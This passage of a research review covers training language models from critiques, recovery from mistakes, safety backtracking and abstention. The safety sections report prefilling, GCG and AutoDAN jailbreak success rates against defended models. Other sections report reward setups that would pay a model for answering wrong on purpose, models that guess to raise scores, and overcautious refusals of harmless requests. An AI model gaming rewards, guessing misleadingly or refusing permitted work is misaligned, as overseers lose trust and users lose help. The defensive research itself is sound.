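|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (routes in a grid) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
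| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Multi-turn training improved the revisions, but on most tasks it improved first attempts no more than GRPO without critiques did. The model had learned to use critiques, which it wouldn't have at test time. Binary Matrix was a large exception, with multi-turn training coming close to the two new methods.

The new methods helped most on the puzzles, where the training and test problems came from the same generator. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller, and the three-point gain on AIME equals about one problem out of 30. An AI judge scored creative writing from 1 to 10, and self-distillation averaged 8.80 on stories, compared with 6.83 for GRPO.

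Song and colleagues found that copying only the successful revisions did worse than self-distillation on both tasks where they compared the two. They attribute the gap to leaving out the failed revisions. But the baseline also gives successful revisions less weight on questions the model can already answer. This weighting probably helped WAPO without any penalties, so the failed revisions may not explain the whole difference.

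A revision with the right answer can also be a poor training example. Song and colleagues show a logic puzzle in which the revision includes a plan to test assumptions but gives the right answer without testing any. Because the reward depends on the answer, training reinforces the incomplete reasoning too.

### Using feedback to find the wrong token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the revision. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the model the feedback and has it recalculate the probability of each token in its original attempt. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

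$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{question, feedback, earlier tokens})}{\pi(y_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})}$$

Suppose the model has written "17 × 4 is" and gives 58 a probability of 60% and 68 a probability of 30%. When the model also sees the feedback, these probabilities change to 5% and 90%. The advantages are about −2.5 for 58 and +1.1 for 68. The feedback barely changes the probability of the correct line "17 × 20 is 340", so SDPO, unlike GRPO, hardly penalises it.

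SDPO calculates advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so the token "68" gains probability even though the model didn't write it. The update therefore combines a penalty with a correction. SDPO doesn't need to generate extra text, only to make a second pass over the existing attempt.

For programming problems, the feedback was error messages and failed tests, along with one of the model's own correct solutions if it had found any. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. It also did better than GRPO on science questions and tool use (70.2% against 66.6%), where the environment reported only whether an answer was right and the model's correct attempts served as feedback on its incorrect ones.

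Error messages also help before the model has solved a problem even once. On problems where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of success, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, which is weaker in small models. It beat GRPO by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B but only slightly on Qwen3-0.6B, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped Qwen3-0.6B and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Training also eventually diverged if the copy of the model that received the feedback changed as fast as the copy being trained. Hübotter and colleagues solved this by updating the copy that received the feedback more slowly.

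### Mistakes that matter later

SDPO compares probabilities one token at a time, so it can miss an early choice that causes problems only later. For example, a model might begin a proof with an unhelpful substitution. If the substitution is still about as likely when the model is given the feedback, SDPO will adjust the lines that follow but not the substitution itself.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can happen in a problem with two steps and three possible actions. The student (the model without feedback) and the teacher (the model with it) disagree only at the second step, and only after certain first choices. The token-by-token update to the first choice is therefore zero, so the student never changes that choice, and its average reward is 1/3. The full gradient has another term,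 which penalizes each choice for the disagreement that follows from it. Including that term changes the first choice and raises the average reward to 2/5.

How often this matters in practice depends on the feedback. The teacher receives it before the first token, so it can penalize a bad opening immediately if the feedback makes the fault clear.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that moving towards a better teacher can temporarily make the student worse. Suppose an excellent answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0:

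| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 65% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |

The teacher and student differ most on the mediocre answer, so SDPO's objective (in its basic form, reverse KL divergence) mainly lowers that answer's probability. In a small step of the kind the proof considers, nearly four fifths of the probability it loses goes to the bad answer, and the average reward falls. If the teacher stayed fixed, the student would eventually match it and earn a higher average reward than it started with, so the problem is in the intermediate updates. The problem is more serious when the teacher is a copy of the student and changes along with it.

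The paper's own method, DistIL, takes from DAgger the idea of asking an expert about situations the learner reaches through its own actions. The expert is the teacher, which supplies probabilities for the next token. The student learns to match these directly, and an additional term passes later disagreement with the teacher back to earlier choices.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
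| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Science questions, Olmo3-7B | 62.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 46.7 | 48.2 |

These results support the method as a whole more than they support the objection about later consequences. Agrawal and colleagues tested the additional term separately only on materials science, where removing it lowered accuracy and made training less stable. That was also the subject where the full method compared least favorably with the other methods. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2%, compared with 75.9% for SDPO and 77.1% for GRPO.

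### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the RLIF group) train a *feedback-conditional policy*. The model is given a comment followed by a question, and learns by ordinary supervised fine-tuning to produce the answer that received the comment. The training examples include both good and bad answers, and the method uses neither revisions nor advantages. At test time, the prompt begins with a favourable comment, much as Amin and colleagues' robot receives the label "Advantage: positive".

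In the ideal case, this follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{comment}) \propto P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{comment} \mid \text{answer})$$

Suppose a model is right 25% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" on 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Asking the model for an answer that would earn this comment then raises its accuracy to about 73%.

One round of this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, while training it to copy only correct answers raised the average to 30.4%. Luo and colleagues then repeatedly had the model generate answers conditioned on favourable comments, collected new comments on those answers and trained the model on them. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% reached with GRPO.

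The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a highly critical one, so training on bad answers didn't prevent it from giving good ones. However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in context may learn to follow wrong ones too. When favourable comments praised conciseness, answers became shorter with each round and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues filtered those comments out.

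They also fine-tuned the model to write the critiques, without reinforcement learning, and its average fell to 9.1%. Song and colleagues found that critique prediction worked, but they used it in addition to rewards and had more detailed critiques.

### Complaints from real users

Users give less helpful criticism than a large model told to find mistakes. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users rarely give high-quality feedback, and that when an assistant drifted off topic, participants tended to withdraw instead of writing a more specific comment.

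Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether real complaints are worth learning from. They took complaints from two collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini wrote two sets of new replies to the original requests, one with the complaints included in its input and one without. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set. Because the same stronger model wrote both sets, the comparison isolates the effect of the complaints.

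| Model and data | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints mostly improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but always worsened them on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already clear.

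A complaint often contains information that nobody could have inferred from the request. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. A model should not learn from this exchange to answer the first message with a vegan recipe. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and reports that a model classified only 47.9% of complaints as ones that would apply to anyone asking the same question.

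Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless blame much of user feedback's poor reputation on faulty evaluation. Before training anything, Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare the two kinds of reply to LMSYS requests. The model scored the reply written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

To test such judges, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers. In one, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers with and without feedback. When only the version with feedback fixed the error, a judge should always prefer that version. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 80.9% of cases for Qwen's answers but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's. With complaints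 from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Judges seem to miss the same errors that models fail to fix without feedback. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was 87.7% accurate on errors it had been able to fix without feedback and 72.2% accurate on errors it had not.

The figures for real conversations are unreliable because the automatic check of whether a reply had resolved the complaint agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa for planted errors was 0.81. Poor judging could well explain the reward model's preferences, but it explains the losses on WildBench less well, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and the complaints helped on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision, though they expect their findings to carry over to training.

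### Correction, information or a stronger critic

A model that learns from critiques might benefit from a response to its own mistake, from extra information about the task, or from a better critic's knowledge. Song and colleagues' main comparison mixes all three. In one control, they replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But some of that content was the solution itself. In one grid puzzle the critic listed every square on the route, and in one algebra problem it wrote out the final sum. A control in which the large model solved the problems and the small one copied its solutions would show how much the critiques added beyond the solutions.

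SDPO's feedback came from running code and from the model's own successful solutions, not from a stronger critic. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single number per answer, as in GRPO, the method still beat GRPO. The extra information therefore helped even without locating the error, and locating it helped further. After 60 steps, accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

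The feedback-conditional policy, by contrast, had almost no advantage over GRPO, although it learned from comments and GRPO learned from scores. GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores, so the critic was the same. But the two training methods differ so much that one could be failing to use information that the other would use. Within the feedback-conditional method, replacing a reviewer's precise comments with casual, user-style ones lowered the average by 2.5 points.

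Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the amount of information in the feedback most directly. Without feedback, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the planted errors. It fixed 59.5% when told only that there was an error, 65.9% when told what the error was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. All three kinds of feedback were negative, so the differences between them come from their content. About a third of the total gain came from telling the model only that there was an error.

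The best comparison of a correction with a demonstration comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who trained models on reference solutions to 738 mathematics problems chosen because the base model couldn't solve them. GRPO left the models unchanged because it had no successful attempts to learn from. Qwen3-4B started with an accuracy of 50.3% on AIME 2025. Fine-tuning it on the solutions lowered this to 43.1%, while DistIL, which used the same solutions as feedback on the model's own attempts, raised it to 55.3%. Since the solutions were the same, the gain came from how the training used them. SDPO also applied the solutions to the model's own attempts but scored 49.6%, so doing that wasn't enough by itself.

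## Experiments on training models to recover from mistakes

A model that trains only on good solutions gets no practice at continuing after a wrong step. Penalties don't necessarily provide that practice either, because they make the wrong step rarer, so the model reaches the situations that follow it less often. Repair training creates those situations deliberately, by putting a mistake in the training text or in an attempt the model has to finish. The risk is that the model learns to make the mistake as well as repair it.

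### Mistakes in pretraining text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained models on grade-school word problems written by a program. A problem might ask how many backpacks a school has and list facts linking that number to a dozen others. The solution calculates the numbers one at a time. Because the arithmetic is easy, the typical mistake is to start calculating a number before knowing the ones it depends on.

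The program could insert such mistakes and correct them without error. Before some solution steps, it named a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, added a marker meaning "go back", and continued with a correct step. Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so models whose text contained mistakes were trained on fewer problems. The test problems were longer than any in training.

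| Chance of a false start before each step | Accuracy, 23 operations | Accuracy, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 81.7% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

(The two columns come from separate models, trained on problems of up to 15 and up to 21 operations.)

The models rarely copied the mistakes. When the training text had a 20% chance of a false start, they made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem, even on long problems, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation and the models mostly chose likely continuations. At 50%, they made two to four false starts per problem. Excluding the mistaken words from the loss reduced that number but barely changed accuracy, so copying was a minor problem in these experiments.

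Noticing a mistake was much easier than fixing it. In a model trained only on error-free text, a small add-on could detect with 99% accuracy, from the model's internal states, whether a step was premature. But when Ye and colleagues used this detector to make the model back up and try again at random, accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections raised accuracy to about 95%.

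Adding the skill later was also difficult. Fine-tuning a model pretrained on error-free data with LoRA, which trains a small number of extra parameters and freezes the rest, didn't work. Retraining all the parameters worked, but took about as much data as pretraining.

This experiment compared repair directly with demonstrations, since both kinds of text contained correct solutions and were equal in amount. It didn't include penalties. The mistakes were also all of one kind, so the training text could easily cover the ones the model would make.

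### SCoRe and the unchanged answer

Real mistakes are more varied, and a model's mistakes change as it learns. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered both problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their models answered a question, received an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems, as percentages of all problems.

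| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on its successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

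Fine-tuning on successful corrections taught the model to change its answer, but not when to change it. With the paired data, adding examples in which both answers were right made the model stop correcting anything.

The corrections also didn't transfer to the model's own new mistakes. In a programming test, a model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When each model revised its own programs, the fine-tuned model's score fell 1.8 points between attempts, while SCoRe's rose 12.2.

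Training on fresh attempts solves the second problem but not the first. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on the two attempts, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as making a mistake and fixing it, and it is probably easier to learn.

SCoRe therefore works in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can then improve its score only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

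$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 10. The second answer gets a reward of 11 if it fixes a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it stays wrong and −10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

With this bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2, so a model that maximised the total would get the first answer wrong on purpose. SCoRe removes that incentive by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a deliberately wrong first answer loses its point and gets none of the bonus. Q-OIL used a similar separation to stop a robot from getting stuck on purpose to collect a bonus for human help.

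Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first, with $\alpha$ reduced to 1. The model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. That run provides little evidence about whether models learn to make deliberate mistakes, because the bonus was so small that a fixed mistake earned the first answer only 1.6, while two right answers earned it 1.8.

Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Reinforcement learning on single answers, the usual mixture of rewards and penalties, gave the best first answers (61.8%), but accuracy fell 2.4 points when the model had to check them. This is fairly direct evidence that learning to avoid mistakes doesn't teach a model to fix them. However, SCoRe needed two answers to reach a final accuracy only 2.6 points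 above the single-answer model's first attempt.

### Safety beyond the first words

The gap between avoiding mistakes and recovering from them is wider in safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Those opening words themselves prevent many harmful answers. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

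Reinforcement learning can easily stop once the model almost always refuses from the first word. If it does so 999 times in 1,000, penalties can act on only one answer in 1,000 to change what the model does after an unsafe opening. An attacker can still make the model's answer start with such an opening.

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, they placed the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer half the time, and directly after the request otherwise. Only the refusal counted towards the loss. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its original answers.

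| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Decoding parameters | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the comparison was only with the starting model. The results suggest that the recovery practice helped, but measuring how much it added would have required a version fine-tuned on the same refusals without the harmful openings.

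### Backing out of an unsafe answer

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) did include such a comparison in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They gave models a special reset marker. When a model writes this marker, the system discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows.

The model was first trained on supervised examples that continued a partly unsafe answer with the marker and a safe reply, and then with DPO on two kinds of response pairs. In the first, the preferred response was an unsafe opening followed by the marker and a safe reply, and the rejected response was the complete unsafe answer. In the second, the preferred response was a safe answer, and the rejected response started safely, reset and became unsafe, which discouraged needless resets.

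The two responses in each pair begin with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out of the DPO loss. The pairs therefore directly train the model only to abandon an unsafe opening, not to avoid one. The baseline used the same data without resets, so its DPO stage penalised the unsafe answer from the first word. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, baseline | Llama-3-8B, backtracking | Gemma-2-2B, baseline | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking |
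|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no attack | 5.2 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Prefilling | 85.0 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| GCG | 62.5 | 16.5 | 77.0 | 32.0 |
| AutoDAN | 84.0 | 37.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Adaptive attack on backtracking | 73.0 | 21.0 | 82.0 | 27.5 |

This experiment directly compares repair with a penalty on the same data, and repair was much more robust. But the penalty was a weak comparison, since the baseline's DPO stage had hardly changed its safety (Llama gave 5.3% unsafe responses before that stage), perhaps because only about a tenth of the training pairs concerned safety.

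After the supervised stage alone, Llama reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the harmful requests, compared with 49.9% after DPO. Some of those resets came after a safe opening. On these requests, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%, but making the marker slightly less likely removed most of the delay and slowdown. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. MT-Bench scores rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

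Restarting a long answer is wasteful when only one phrase is the problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point in the text and replacing only the faulty part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far to go back.

### Flawed starting thoughts

Reasoning models can also make mistakes in the reasoning they write before answering. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning and had them continue it. The share of safe answers from one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%.

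RECAP, a training method from Peng and colleagues, starts half of the safety-related attempts with flawed thoughts. These are unsafe if the request is harmful, or overcautious and leading towards a refusal if the request only sounds dangerous. The model has to change course to earn its reward, and it is trained only on the words it writes itself. The researchers compared RECAP with ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, including 3,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

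| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 42.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| StrongREJECT with flawed starting thoughts | 55.0 | 20.8 | 1.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 75.6 | 27.1 | 11.3 |
| GCG | 69.8 | 29.0 | 11.9 |

The comparison between DAPO and RECAP is the most direct test of whether penalised models lack practice at recovering from errors. Both methods rewarded good final answers and penalised bad ones, and differed mainly in where some of the training attempts began. Plain StrongREJECT requests did not reveal a difference between the two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which each gave 1.0% unsafe responses. With flawed starting thoughts, the rates were 19.5% for DAPO and 1.9% for RECAP.

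Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests too. On XSTest, which tests for this, DAPO lowered the Llama model's helpfulness score from 90.4 to 78.0, while RECAP raised it to 91.9. RECAP's mathematical accuracy was at least as good as DAPO's, and the total length of its responses was similar.

Another control supports the explanation that learning to recover matters. When Peng and colleagues started the model's attempts with *safe* thoughts, it became less safe than with no starting thoughts, apparently because it could earn the reward by following them. Using flawed starting thoughts for every harmful request was also worse than using them for half, because the model then never practiced starting safely by itself.

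Part of RECAP's advantage may come from how it interacts with DAPO, which discards groups in which every attempt is correct. A model that is already safe often produces such groups. Flawed thoughts make some attempts fail, so DAPO keeps more groups for training.

Penalties can also affect more than the first words of a response if the training data include the later ones. DPO on stored unsafe responses penalises every word in them, including those the model would now rarely reach. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that running DPO in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and made models more resistant to prefilling. So penalised models need not be fragile after an unsafe opening. Their robustness seems to depend on whether training covers the situations that follow one, and repair training is one way to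 cover them.

### Recovery in long tasks

In a long task, a mistake can go unnoticed for dozens of steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents worked on office-style tasks averaging more than 60 steps. They collected 619 failed runs and identified the decisive mistake in each. Then they restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps after the mistake and let the agent continue.

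Even strong models rarely recovered from mistakes. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start but only 21.7% of those resumed from its own failed attempts. Across the three strongest models, the recovery rate was 18.0% with no help, 24.3% when the agents knew there had been an error, and 36.8% when they also knew where it was. When an error had spread from one application to another, unaided agents returned to the original application only a third of the time, and otherwise kept patching the later documents.

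To make training data, Hu and colleagues gave agents hints until they recovered, kept the recoveries that passed an automatic check, and removed the hints. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these recoveries.

| Steps since the mistake | Recovered before training | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 9.7% |
| 15 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20 or 25 | 0% | 0% |

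Training on the recovery data raised the overall rate from 0.35% to 10.33%, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens of error-free demonstrations left it at 0.35%. Success from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5% with the recovery data and to 13.8% with the demonstrations. The experiment compared repair directly with demonstrations, though a stronger model supplied about a fifth of the recoveries. It didn't test penalties.

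The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, which probably explains much of the failure at longer distances. By 25 steps, they could no longer see evidence of the mistake, and none of the six untrained models recovered either.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) made a similar comparison with a fixed amount of training data. Including recoveries raised success after an error from 12.1% to 22.1%. Including only recoveries of up to five steps raised it to 20.7%.

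*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares recovery practice with methods that penalise failure. Small models that call software tools often respond to an error message by repeating the same invalid call. Fission-GRPO takes a failed call, adds an error message and applies GRPO to several new attempts from that point. The method outperformed ordinary GRPO on a test of multi-step tool use. With Qwen3-8B, it improved the recovery rate by 5.7 points and raised overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. But it also used extra attempts and error messages from a simulator that had seen the correct call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recovery practice.

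*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) studies models that plan physical tasks. Training roughly doubled their strict success rate, from 11.7% to 23.3% on short tasks and from 9.6% to 18.5% on long ones. This is an even weaker test of repair, because the figures only compare models before and after training.

Penalties can discourage recovery. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which studies agents that analyse satellite images, points out that a successful run can score below its group's average because it took extra steps to fix a mistake. Suppose one run succeeds at once and scores 1.0, while another makes an error, fixes it and scores 0.8. If these are the only two runs in the group, GRPO gives every step of the second run an advantage of −1, including the steps that fixed the error. The model may then learn to give up after an error. The paper proposes cancelling the penalty on steps that repaired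 a mistake, and the reward on mistaken steps in runs that ended well.

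## Experiments on refusing and declining to answer

Penalties can also teach a model not to attempt a task. A simulated robot that stands still makes no bad moves, and a language model can avoid wrong answers by saying "I don't know" and harmful ones by refusing. Sometimes saying "I don't know" or refusing is the best response, so trainers need to reward caution on some requests but not on all of them.

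### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average if it answers. That beats zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty ($c = 0$), the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 0.5 for $c = 1$, 0.75 for $c = 3$ and 0.9 for $c = 9$. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

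Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because nearly everyone grades them with $c = 0$, so a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Some false beliefs are unavoidable after pretraining, because no general pattern predicts a birthday that the training text mentions once or never. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but that would score zero, while a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

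OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the formula to the example's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, $c=1$ | Score, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite making nearly three times as many errors as the more cautious model. When errors carry more than a small penalty, the more cautious model scores much higher, though even it would have done better by never answering.

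Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps only a little. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of $c = 3$ and $c = 9$. (The 2026 paper also corrects the earlier one, which mistakenly paired the 0.75 threshold with a penalty of 2.) In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found an even weaker response when they tested 11 models on mathematics, medicine and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

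### Rewards with three levels

If grading causes the guessing, changing the reward during training should reduce it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GRPO. Its three-level reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The two-level version also gave −1 for an abstention.

With the group average as the baseline, the three-level reward applies Chow's rule to the model's own attempts. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's average is negative, that is, when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If eight attempts include one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average is −0.375 and training reinforces abstaining. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is +0.25 and training discourages abstaining.

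The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
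| Three-level, abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-level, abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The three-level reward led to half as many errors as the two-level reward but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Both rewards gave −1 to a wrong answer, so the improvement came from no longer treating "I don't know" as an error. The extra abstentions were also mostly appropriate. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

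Across four sets of questions, the loss of accuracy was larger. Average accuracy was 44.4% with three reward levels and 52.2% with two, while error rates were 18.8% and 47.7%, respectively. Rewarding abstention made the tradeoff worse on CRAG, where a half-point bonus reduced errors by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results, finding that moderate bonuses cut wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

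Demonstrations, as well as penalties, can make a model too cautious. The model in the third row was trained on "I don't know" as the correct answer to questions it had failed 256 times. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it then abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, whereas the untrained model had got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-level reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. Training on fixed "I don't know" labels doesn't teach a model when it should answer, whereas the reward discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right. Models that learned "I don't know" as a replacement answer in unlearning experiments also overused it.

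### Raising the price of a mistake

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty itself. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH with penalties from 0 to 10.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and only one point of right answers. A penalty of 10 removed about 26 points of right answers and fewer than 9 points of wrong ones. On these figures, the most cautious model is better than the unpenalised one only if a mistake does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

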